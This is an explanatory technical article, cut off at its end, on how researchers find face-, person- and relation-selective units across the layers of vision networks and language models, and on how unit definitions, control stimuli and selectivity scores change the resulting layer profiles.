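# Where Units Selective for Faces, People and Relations Appear Across the Layers of Neural Networks

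## Selective units and the layers they sit in

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in such a list is a unit, and the number there for a given picture or sentence is the unit's activation. Most units in a large network respond to many unrelated inputs. Selective units respond much more to one category than to everything researchers compare it with. Vision and language models contain units selective for faces, for particular people, and for relations such as "mother of".

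Several groups have counted selective units layer by layer and found that units of a given kind tend to be concentrated in one stretch of the network. This pattern seems to reflect how networks are organised, but it also depends a good deal on how researchers define "layer" and "unit", and neither term has a fixed meaning across the two main kinds of network.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of pixels and scans it with kernels, which are small squares of weights. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the kernel by the matching weight, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The totals form a new grid of numbers, called a channel, which shows where in the image the kernel's pattern occurs. A layer has many kernels and therefore many channels, and the next layer's kernels scan those channels instead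 of pixels.

A kernel is therefore not the same as a unit. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier still studied in this field, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Its fifth convolutional layer applies 256 kernels at 13 × 13 positions, which makes 43,264 units. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, count each of these separately because they found that units with the same kernel differ in selectivity across positions. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) instead treats a whole channel as one unit. By that convention the same AlexNet layer has 256 units, so the choice of convention alone can make raw counts differ by a factor of 169.

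A unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, widens with depth because a kernel in the second layer covers a patch of first-layer units, each of which already covers a patch of pixels. In AlexNet, which takes images 227 pixels wide, the kernel and step sizes give receptive fields 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels wide in the five convolutional layers. A first-layer unit can respond to an edge or a blob of colour, but not to a whole face that fills the picture, because most of the face lies outside its field.

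Later vision networks are deeper. ResNet-50, which appears in many of the studies, has a convolutional stem followed by four modules. Each module is made of several blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output.

### Transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a long vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless a layer in between cancels it.

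A layer adds to the stream in two steps. The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions: at the token "Obama", attention can fetch the fact that the previous token was "Barack". The second is the feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. One vector detects a pattern in the residual stream and so sets the neuron's activation, a. The other, w, is what the neuron writes. If h is the stream at some position, the MLP turns it into

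h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

with one term for each neuron in the layer. Setting one activation to zero removes exactly one term from that layer's sum, which is why researchers find it so convenient to switch a single neuron off and look at what the model can no longer do.

Definitions of a neuron also differ. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) count every column of three weight matrices in each MLP as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in Llama-2-7B, Meta's 32-layer language model. About a sixth of these are coordinates of the MLP's output to the residual stream, and the rest come in pairs, with each pair setting one activation. Under the narrower definition, which counts one neuron per activation, the model has 352,256.

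Like a kernel, an MLP neuron has the same weights at every position. Researchers still count it as one unit, and must choose where in the text to read its activation. Yona and colleagues read it at the last token of a name, while Liu and colleagues average it over the whole prompt.

### What "layer 5" means

The fifth layer is the last convolutional layer in AlexNet but is close to the input in a language model, so comparing the two requires relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers. That number depends on what is counted as a layer. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, measured ResNet-50 at 17 points, although the "50" refers to 50 layers with weights.

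| Network | Layers counted | Relative depth of the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers only | 5 | 100% |
| AlexNet, all layers | 8 | 63% |
| ResNet-50, as Lu and Wang measured it | 17 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (language model) | 28 | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 32 | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B (language model) | 40 | 13% |

Many language-model papers number layers from zero, so "layers 0–5" of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B means the first six of its 28 layers, or the first 21% of the network.

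Even when relative depth is correct, layers at the same relative depth in two networks are not necessarily equivalent. A unit a fifth of the way through a convolutional network still has access to only part of the image, while a transformer has by then applied several attention layers, each of which can combine words from opposite ends of a sentence. The inputs also differ, since a vision network has to assemble a face from pixels and a language model receives a name as one or a few tokens.

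CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match images with their captions. The image network can be a ResNet-50, so Lu and Wang can compare it with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs.

### Where the question came from

More than forty years ago, neuroscientists found single cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys that fire for faces and hardly at all for other things. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, describe an experiment that tested each cell with over 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 most effective images all contained faces, and every other image drew less than a fifth of the maximum response. They also concede that no such test is ever complete, because there are infinitely many things that are not faces and an untested one might activate the cell. The same problem applies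 to any claim that a unit in a neural network is "face-selective".

Researchers studying humans mostly use fMRI, which tracks blood flow and pools the activity of very many cells at each point. In the 1990s Kanwisher and others used it to find the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to objects. Its location varies slightly between people, so map coordinates are a poor way to find it, and researchers adopted the localiser instead. EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?* describes the procedure, in which researchers scan each person on a fixed contrast, such as faces against objects, take the region that the contrast picks out, and then measure that region's response in a separate experiment or on data held back from the first step.

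This carries over naturally to networks. Unit 10,941 in one network has nothing to do with unit 10,941 in another that started from different random weights, so a researcher has to find face units by what they respond to. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes doing this with the same images that brain-imaging laboratories use, then checking the results on a second image set. In a network, researchers can also measure every unit separately, which they cannot do with a brain scanner.

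### Concept cells and the grandmother cell

Interest in cells that respond to individual people goes back to *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The team showed pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects to eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for almost nothing else among 87 pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her in costume as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry", although these have no visual feature in common. Researchers later named such cells concept cells.

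Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently across different views of the same person or thing. Only eight responded to both an individual and that individual's written name. A "unit" here is a signal on an electrode, and 650 of the 993 were multi-units, which combine the activity of several cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a larger share in later recordings, where 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name.

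These findings revived a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, about a surgeon who cured a man of his overbearing mother by removing the brain cells that stood for her, and who then went looking for grandmother cells. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, three members of the 2005 team retell the story with several thousand mother cells. In Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, the surgeon deletes just one. This second version matches how people usually understand the term "grandmother cell", as a single cell that stands for one concept, so that losing the cell means losing the concept.

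The rival idea is a distributed code, in which a pattern over many units represents a concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. Such a code can represent more concepts with the same number of units. Ten grandmother cells can stand for ten people, whereas ten units that are each on or off can form 1,024 patterns. However, no single unit's activation means much by itself in a distributed code.

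The researchers who discovered concept cells place them somewhere between strict grandmother cells and a fully distributed code. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so if exactly one of them stood for Jennifer Aniston, the chance of hitting it with a few electrodes would be tiny. They conclude that there must be many such cells, with a rough upper bound of a million per concept. A day after finding the Aniston cell, they tried more pictures, and it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The sampling argument does not apply to artificial networks, where a search can cover every unit, so finding one unit for a person is not evidence that there are others. But as with the Aniston cell, a unit that seems selective for one person may also respond to people who weren't in the test.

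### Four targets

Face units, units for people and units for facts about people are different, but they are easy to confuse.

A unit may respond to any face. This is what the fusiform localiser finds, and what most layer counts in vision networks report.

A face unit may respond to only one person's face, but many do not, so counting face units does not show how many are selective for a single person. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* notes that most face cells in monkeys respond to different individuals with different strengths. A group of such cells could tell people apart even if no cell responded to only one person. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, call the one-cell-per-face account a straw man.

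A unit in a language model may respond to a person named in text. It should still respond when the wording changes, for example to a nickname, a misspelling or the same name in another language.

Finally, a unit may respond to a relation. A fact, in the sense these studies use, has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. In Liu and colleagues' example the subject is NVIDIA, the relation is "has as chief executive" and the object is Jensen Huang. A relation unit should respond when a prompt asks for a chief executive, whichever company it names. (In images, the relation might be that one figure is facing another.)

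Every prompt about a fact contains both a subject and a relation, so an experimenter has to keep one fixed and vary the other. Yona and colleagues keep the subject fixed and vary the relation, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Liu and colleagues keep the relation fixed and vary the subject, then test the units they find on subjects they didn't use to find them.

### Three claims about depth

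Published layer counts support three claims, at least on a first reading.

Face-selective units appear in the middle and late layers of vision networks. In untrained AlexNet networks, Baek and colleagues found hardly any in the first two convolutional layers and most in the last three. Lu and Wang found that the share of these units in a trained ResNet-50 rose with depth, then fell near the end.

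Units for named people appear in the early layers of language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 names that Yona and colleagues tried, though the list included countries and cities as well as people.

Relation units sit in the middle layers, which is where Liu and colleagues found most of theirs in Llama-2-7B.

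## Choosing the comparison, the unit and the selectivity score

All three claims depend on lists of selective units. To make such a list, a researcher has to decide what to compare faces, names or relations with, which number to record from each unit, and how large a difference counts as selective. Any of these decisions can change the layer profile, which is the number or share of selective units in each layer plotted against depth.

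### Images to compare with faces

Many studies of face units take their stimulus images from brain-imaging studies. A common choice is fLoc, a localiser from 2015 that now exists in several versions. The version in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* has five domains with two categories each: child and adult faces, headless bodies and limbs, corridors and houses, words and pseudowords, and shovels and pens. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* uses only adult faces, headless bodies, pseudowords, cars and houses.

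Each control category rules out a different explanation for why a unit responds most to faces. Cars and tools rule out units that respond to any single object in the middle of the picture. Houses and corridors rule out units that respond to any large, detailed scene, and words rule out units that respond to fine, high-contrast marks. Bodies are probably the most important control, because without them a unit that responds to living things, or to people in general, would respond more to faces than to anything else in the set. The bodies are shown without heads because a head would include a face. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face cells in monkeys and included pictures of animals with the heads greyed out, presumably for the same reason.

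Scrambled images control for simpler properties such as brightness and contrast, and researchers make them in two ways. Fourier scrambling treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different widths and orientations, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts it by a random amount. This produces a cloudy texture that has the original's contrast at every scale but none of its shapes. *Dynamic stimuli demonstrate a categorical representation of facial expression in the amygdala* uses this method on faces, bodies, objects and places. Block scrambling cuts pictures into squares and shuffles them. In *Direct comparison of contralateral bias and face/scene selectivity in human occipitotemporal cortex*, the pictures are 768 pixels wide and the squares 48, so each picture supplies 256 squares, which the researchers swapped across images. Block scrambling keeps short pieces of real edges and textures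 but adds straight lines where the squares meet. A unit that responds to curved edges would respond more to faces than to Fourier-scrambled images, so it could be mistaken for a face-selective unit. Block-scrambled images are more likely to reveal the mistake because they keep pieces of those edges. However, the block-scrambling study scrambled only objects, and controlling for the low-level content of faces requires scrambled faces.

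An even tighter control changes only the arrangement of the parts. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses pareidolia, which is seeing a face in something like a power socket. It takes a face-like region and a control region from the same photograph, then subtracts the rate at which a model answers "human" for the control from the rate for the face-like region. It also uses plain patches of the image's average colour to measure how often the model gives that answer when there is nothing to see. The study measures whole models' answers, but a researcher could apply the same subtraction to a single unit's activation.

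No fixed set of categories is enough to establish selectivity, though. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling", and criticizes the use of neural networks to verify the standard picture of category-selective regions instead of testing it.

The obvious remedy is a broader sample. Shi and colleagues used 1,525 faces and 1,392 varied objects, and a network can be tested on many more images. But photographs gathered from the web often contain people whom the labels don't mention, so a real face unit can appear to respond to "bicycle" or "stage". Small controlled sets and large uncontrolled ones have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both.

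The number of categories can also affect a score directly. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, define a unit's selectivity for a concept as its strength of association with that concept divided by the sum of its associations with all the concepts tested. A unit with no preference would score 0.5 with two concepts and 0.05 with twenty. Knauer and Rodner note that small concept sets tend to give higher values.

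### Prompts to compare with a name or a relation

In text, Yona and colleagues keep a name fixed and vary the words around it, which rules out neurons that respond to a phrase such as "the origin of". They also run 399 prompts that are not about any particular entity, and normalize each neuron's activation by its mean and standard deviation on those prompts. They then rank neurons by a stability score, which is high when activation is strong and consistent across the prompts containing the name.

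The generic prompts rule out neurons that are always active, but prompts about other people are needed to rule out a neuron that responds to every famous name. The more similar those people are to the target person, the better the control. For Barack Obama, prompts about other American presidents are a harder test than prompts about Paris.

Finding units selective for a relation requires the reverse design. For each relation, Liu and colleagues collect prompts about many subjects, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and draw four times as many negative prompts at random from the other eleven relations. If the negative prompts have the same question-and-answer form, responding to that form does not raise a neuron's selectivity score.

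Two alternative explanations are harder to exclude. The first is that a neuron responds to company names. Such a neuron would separate the two groups fairly well, because every prompt about chief executives names a company, while many of the negative prompts name people or landmarks. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found extensive overlap between the neurons for "has as chief executive" and those for "has as headquarters", two relations that both start from a company. The second is that a neuron responds to the token "CEO" without representing who runs which company, which would also separate the groups very well. A stricter design would phrase each relation in several ways with no content word in common (for example, "Who runs NVIDIA?") and draw the negative prompts from relations with the same kind of subject.

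Liu and colleagues also discard every prompt that the model answers wrongly, since the activations in a failed attempt may be unrelated to the fact. This is reasonable, but it biases the sample towards well-known facts.

### Which number to record

To get a single number for a whole convolutional kernel, a researcher has to combine its activations at all image positions, usually by taking the mean, the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) uses the mean.

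The choice between the maximum, the L2 norm and the mean matters when a kernel responds in only one place. Suppose a kernel covers 13 × 13 positions. One image produces an activation of 10 at a single position and 0 at the other 168, and another produces 0.1 everywhere. The first image scores higher on the maximum (10 against 0.1) and the L2 norm (10 against 1.3), but lower on the mean (0.06 against 0.1). The mean therefore understates the response of a kernel that detects one small feature of a face.

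Testing single units favours those with receptive fields at the centre of the image, because localiser faces usually appear there. A unit with the same weights but a receptive field in a corner is less likely to pass the selectivity test.

Researchers can also record a unit's response before or after the nonlinearity, the step that usually replaces negative totals with zero. Many selectivity scores divide by the sum of two mean responses, which only makes sense if neither mean is negative. If a unit averages 1 for faces and −0.9 for other images, the difference divided by the sum is 1.9/0.1, or 19, although the maximum should be 1. If it averages −1 for faces and −3 for other images, the score is −0.5, even though the unit prefers faces.

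Neuroscientists face this problem when subtracting a cell's resting activity makes its response negative. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* sets the index to 1 when the response to faces is positive and the other is negative, and to −1 in the opposite case. *Feature contamination* (2024) measures units after a GELU, a smooth nonlinearity that lets small negative values through, so it uses absolute values and a tiny constant in the denominator. If the network has a nonlinearity whose output is never negative, the simplest solution is to record after it. Even then, some units output zero for every image, which makes their index 0/0. Whether these units are counted in the total affects the layer's percentage of selective units.

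In many current language models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second factor. Yona and colleagues record this product, just before the MLP writes to the residual stream. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, record only the gate. If the gate is 2 and the second factor is −3, Yona and colleagues record −6, while Zhao, Choenni and colleagues record a positive value. If the second factor is 0 instead, the gate is still positive, but the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream.

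The final choice is where in the text to read the activation. In a ten-token prompt, one neuron might have an activation of 8 at the last token of the name and 0 elsewhere, while another has an activation of 1 at every token. The first neuron scores far higher if activations are read only at the end of the name. Averaging over the prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, gives 0.8 for the first and 1 for the second, and a longer prompt would lower the first neuron's average further. Averaging suits relations, which can be spread over several words, but it would be a poor way to look for a neuron that responds to a name. This difference also makes published profiles harder to compare, because the early-layer result for names and the middle-layer result for relations come from different ways of reading a neuron.

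### The scores

Write F for the mean response to faces and N for the mean response to the other images. The **face selectivity index** is

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N).

If responses are never negative, the face-selectivity index (FSI) ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. A unit that responds twice as strongly to faces as to the comparison images has an FSI of 0.33. Researchers often describe the common threshold of 0.3 as "twice as strong", but it corresponds to a ratio of 1.86.

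**d-prime** divides the same difference by the spread of the responses:

d′ = (F − N) / √((s_F² + s_N²) / 2),

where s_F and s_N are the standard deviations for faces and for the other images. In a brain this spread includes noise from one presentation to the next. An ordinary vision network gives the same response to the same picture every time, so the spread is entirely a matter of how much the pictures within each group differ.

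| Unit | Faces | Other images | Standard deviation | FSI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Erratic | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| High baseline | 100 | 90 | 5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

With thresholds of 0.3 for FSI and 0.65 for d′, the steady unit passes both. The erratic unit has the same averages but passes only FSI. The unit with the high baseline passes only d′, because adding a constant to every response lowers FSI but doesn't change d′.

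There is no agreed threshold for d′ either. Shi and colleagues used 0.2 for monkey cells, and 54.5% of the 310 cells in one face patch reached it.

The **Wilcoxon rank-sum test** ignores the size of the responses. It ranks all the images by activation, lowest first, and adds up the ranks of the n faces to get R. Then

U = R − n(n + 1)/2

is the number of face–other pairs in which the face has the higher activation, with ties counting half. If there are m other images, U/(nm) is the chance that a random face beats a random other image. (Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the AUC.) The test turns U into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the unit had no preference.

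A p-value depends on the number of images as well as on the unit. If a unit responds more strongly to the face in 60% of face/non-face pairs, the p-value is about 0.28 with 20 images of each kind and about 0.0005 with 200 of each. With a threshold of p < 0.001, the unit would count as face-selective only with the larger set.

**Intersected t-tests** compare faces with one category at a time. For category k, with mean M_k,

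t = (F − M_k) / √(s_F²/n_F + s_k²/n_k),

and the unit has to pass for every k. Usually the researcher also corrects for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The point of the intersection is clear from a unit that averages 6 for faces, 6 for bodies, and 1 for places, words and objects. If the four other categories are the same size, their overall average is 2.25 and the FSI is 0.45, comfortably above the threshold. The unit cannot tell a face from a headless body, and only the separate comparison with bodies reveals this.

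**Average precision** is the score that Liu and colleagues use for relations. Rank all the prompts from the highest activation to the lowest. At each prompt about the target relation, note what share of the prompts down to that point are about the target. The average of these shares is the AP:

AP = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n) / n.

If two of ten prompts are targets and a neuron ranks them first and fourth, its AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A neuron that ranks prompts at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of targets in the set, about 0.2 with four non-targets per target, so AP values from sets with different shares of targets are not comparable.

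**Class-conditional mean activation selectivity** (CCMAS) is common in work on image classifiers:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest),

where A is whichever class has the highest mean response and μ_rest is the mean for everything else. The formula is that of FSI, but the researcher does not choose the class in advance. With a thousand classes to choose from, some class will often stand out by luck, which pushes CCMAS up.

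### One network under four scores

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested how much the choice of score matters for faces. They showed the fLoc images to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They measured the 2nd, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th of its 13 convolutional layers, after the nonlinearity, and applied four rules for calling a unit face-selective: FSI above 0.3, d′ above 0.65, a rank-sum test at p < 0.001, and intersected t-tests at a corrected p < 0.05.

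For single units, FSI classified up to 20% of a layer as face-selective, and none of the other three scores classified more than 3%. When the positions of each kernel were combined into one number, d′ classified the most kernels as face-selective, up to 35%. Taking the mean over positions consistently gave fewer selective kernels than taking the maximum or the L2 norm.

Lado and Dobs don't explain the reversal, but the table of invented units above suggests a reason. Many single units respond rarely and erratically, which lowers d′ but not FSI. Combining many positions evens out the erratic responses, which raises d′, but it also adds a baseline from positions that respond to anything, which lowers FSI.

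The most important result for layer profiles is that only one of the four scores, FSI, showed the familiar pattern of a vision network having more and more face units towards its later layers. The other three showed no clear rise, although the network and the images were the same. A researcher who reports such a rise should therefore check it with a measure other than FSI.

Of the four scores, FSI came closest to matching the effects of lesioning, but the match was too weak to make it the standard for judging the others. Lado and Dobs also ranked the kernels of the last convolutional layer by lesioning, which means switching kernels off to see how much the network's performance drops. The rank correlation between FSI and the lesion ranking was only −0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. (The sign is presumably negative because rank 1 goes to the most important kernel.)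 The other three scores produced rankings similar to one another and different from both the FSI and lesion rankings.

Lado and Dobs also asked whether the four scores select kernels that carry different information. For each score, they took 96 selected kernels, the smallest number that any score had yielded, and trained a linear classifier on the kernels' activations to tell 100 people apart, using ten photographs of each person. Accuracy was very similar for all four scores, so any of them may do if the aim is to find some kernels that are useful for faces. However, Lado and Dobs describe no comparison with 96 kernels picked at random, so the information may be spread widely through the layer.

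The last comparison used a second network, trained on the same two tasks and measured both after training and with its initial random weights. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the four scores agreed better with one another after training, and their agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. The number of "face units" in an untrained network therefore depends even more on which score the researcher picked.

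### Units that pass one test and fail another

Five years earlier, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, had given a similar warning about objects. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and compared several measures on units in the last three hidden layers. One of these measures was precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that come from a single class. (They used the top 60 for most of the analysis and the top 100 for the figures in the table below.)

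| Unit | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Layer 6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Layer 6, unit 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Layer 7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Layer 5, unit 78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Layer 5, unit 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Unit 31 has the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit examined, yet only 11 of its 100 most activating images belong to one class. Of the 2,239 units analysed in layer 7, 1,487 (about two-thirds) had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 (about 0.6%) had a precision above 0.9, so the number of units counted as highly selective depends heavily on the measure.

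Even the units that do well on both measures are less impressive than they look. Unit 1199 in layer 6 responds to monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show them. But the set contains 1,241 monarch butterflies, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the butterflies, and 72 butterfly photographs don't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches most of the butterflies but also admits many other images. At the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms, about 99% of the images above it show something else, because butterflies make up less than 0.2% of the photographs. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than elsewhere, and that it should not be called a "butterfly detector", though they concede that how strictly to use the word "detector"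 is a question of terminology.

They attribute the problem with CCMAS to units being inactive for many images. Unit 1199, for example, has an activation of zero for nearly 600,000 images. When the average activation for all other images is close to zero, a few strong responses within a class can push the index towards 1. In one extreme case they constructed, a unit that responds to a single image gets a perfect CCMAS. In another, all the most activating images come from the same class, but the unit responds almost as strongly to all the other images, so its CCMAS is only 0.06.

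This affects layer profiles. Average CCMAS rose from 0.49 in layer 5 to 0.84 in layer 6, but the average for each unit's second-best class rose about as much, from 0.46 to 0.82. One unit in layer 7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. So the units in layer 6 weren't each selective for a single class, and much of the rise is probably due to their being silent more often. FSI has the same formula, so some of the rise with depth that Lado and Dobs found may have the same cause.

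Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for scores that avoid these problems. They reasoned that if a concept describes a unit correctly, corrupting the concept's labels should lower the score. One test removes half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. Of 18 measures, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially AP. The difference between two means failed the first test, and the AUC, a rescaled rank-sum statistic, failed the second.

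The measures failed mostly on rare concepts. For example, a unit might respond with 10 to each of the ten pictures of actors in a set of 1,000 images, and with 0 to everything else. Suppose five of those ten pictures show the same actress. If the researcher tests the unit for her alone, the five pictures of other actors hardly raise the average response to the remaining 995 images, so the unit gets an FSI of 0.99, although its AP is only about 0.5. This problem arises in any search for units that respond to one person, so AP is the safer choice there. Nearly all the measures passed the test with added labels when the concept applied to more than a tenth of the inputs, as it does in a localiser where every fifth picture is a face.

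AP can also mislead, because it uses only the order of the activations. A unit that responds with 1.001 to every target and 1.000 to everything else has a perfect AP. The mean activations for targets and for everything else are therefore worth reporting alongside it.

### The selection rule in a language model

In a comparable study of language models, Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons sensitive to particular cultures in three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took the culture labels from the country and language attached to each question in a public test set, although all the questions were in English. For each neuron and each of 25 cultures, they computed the share of tokens at which the neuron's gate was positive. They then used several rules to select the top 1% of neurons for each culture.

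One rule selects the neurons that fire most often for the culture. An entropy rule favors neurons that fire mainly for a few cultures. MAD scores each neuron by the distance between its firing rate for the culture and its average rate over all cultures. The team's own rule, ConAct, uses the gap between a neuron's top culture and the runner-up.

MAD and ConAct select different neurons, though they sound similar. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens for Egypt, 58% for Ethiopia and 10% for each of the other 23 cultures. It scores high under MAD because its rate for Egypt is 46 points from the average, but low under ConAct because that rate is only 2 points above the runner-up. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens for Egypt and 10% for every other culture scores about 20 under both. Because MAD uses absolute distance, it can also select a neuron that fires unusually rarely for a culture.

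The distribution of selected neurons across layers depended on the selection rule. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, MAD selected neurons mainly from layers 15–24, whereas ConAct selected relatively more from layers 0–6. The entropy rule favoured the earliest and latest layers and selected few neurons from layers 21–27. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most selected neurons were in layer 0 and layers 6–8, but MAD tended to skip layers 15–18 and ConAct's selections were spread more evenly over the later half. The paper's introduction places the concentrations in "mid-to-late layers", but its results section places them in early to middle layers.

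Switching the neurons off helps to decide between the rules in some models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the ConAct neurons for a culture lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on questions about that culture and by 0.6 on questions about other cultures. The drops for MAD were 4.6 and 1.3 points, and removing neurons selected only for how often they fired did no harm on average. ConAct is therefore the better rule for that model. In LLaVA, however, the drops were 1.5 and 0.5 points for MAD and 1.4 and 0.6 for ConAct. The two rules tend to select neurons from different parts of the network, and the ablation gives no good reason to believe one layer profile over the other.

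Researchers can select neurons by a fixed quota, such as the top 1%, or by a threshold, such as an FSI above 0.3. A quota always selects the same number of neurons, even from a model that has no selective ones, so it can show where the highest-scoring neurons are but not how many are selective. A threshold lets the number vary, but the result depends on where the researcher sets it.

### Testing on held-out stimuli

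With any selectivity score, researchers select units that scored high on a particular set of inputs, and some of those units scored high by luck. Measuring their selectivity again on the same inputs counts that luck as a property of the unit. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the same data are used first to choose the cases and then to test them.

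The problem is serious in networks because they have so many units to choose from. AlexNet's fifth layer has 43,264. If none of them were really selective for faces and a researcher tested them with 20 faces and 20 other pictures, roughly 1,010 would score a d′ above 0.65 by chance, assuming normally distributed responses. Only about 24 of those would score above 0.65 again on 40 new pictures.

Brain-imaging researchers deal with this by using separate data to define a region and to measure its selectivity. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* defined two face regions from scans made during a memory task, then compared their selectivity using scans from an unrelated task about emotions. Zhao and colleagues used 5,178 questions to find neurons and 5,196 others to test them. Liu and colleagues set aside 50 facts for each relation.

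A random split guards against units selected by chance but not against confounds, because both halves share them. If all the faces in a set are on plain backgrounds and the objects are not, a unit that responds to plain backgrounds will look face-selective in both halves. It is better to test the unit on new examples of whatever it is supposed to ignore. For a face unit this means new people, viewpoints and backgrounds, preferably from a different collection of images, and for a relation neuron it means new subjects and new wording. Liu and colleagues tested their neurons on prompts with new subjects but built those prompts in the same way as the ones used for selection, so a neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would pass both times.

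## Counting selective units layer by layer: an untrained network as worked example

A layer profile gives the fraction of units in each layer that score above a chosen threshold. This is simple to calculate once every unit has a score, but it is harder to know how many units would have passed if the network had learned nothing about faces. Baek and colleagues counted face units in untrained networks, so their study serves as the worked example here.

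It is unclear how much face-selective neurons in the brain depend on visual experience. Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face regions, but people blind from birth have brain regions selective for faces. In an artificial network, researchers can rule out experience completely by leaving the weights at their random starting values.

### The search

Baek and colleagues drew every weight in AlexNet's five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. They set the standard deviation to 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer, to keep signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. They repeated this to make 100 different untrained networks.

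They adapted their images from the fLoc localiser and used six greyscale classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They placed each item on a Fourier-scrambled background and matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size, position and similarity between images of the same class. They used 200 images per class to find face units and held out 60. The set has no headless bodies, which would be a serious gap in a study of trained networks but probably matters less here, since a random network has not learned what people look like.

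A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces, with p < 0.001 on a two-sided rank-sum test. The team did not correct for testing about 650,000 units per network.

They report the result as a share of each layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, give the layer sizes needed to turn these shares into counts. (For Conv1 they give 253,440 units, but 96 kernels at 55 × 55 positions, which is what an image 227 pixels wide produces, make 290,400.)

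| Layer | Units | Face-selective share | Face-selective units | Units expected at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 290,400 | 0.008% | 23 | 145 |
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.047% | 88 | 93 |
| Conv3 | 64,896 | 0.491% | 319 | 32 |
| Conv4 | 64,896 | 0.534% | 347 | 32 |
| Conv5 | 43,264 | 0.579% | 250 | 22 |

### Share against count

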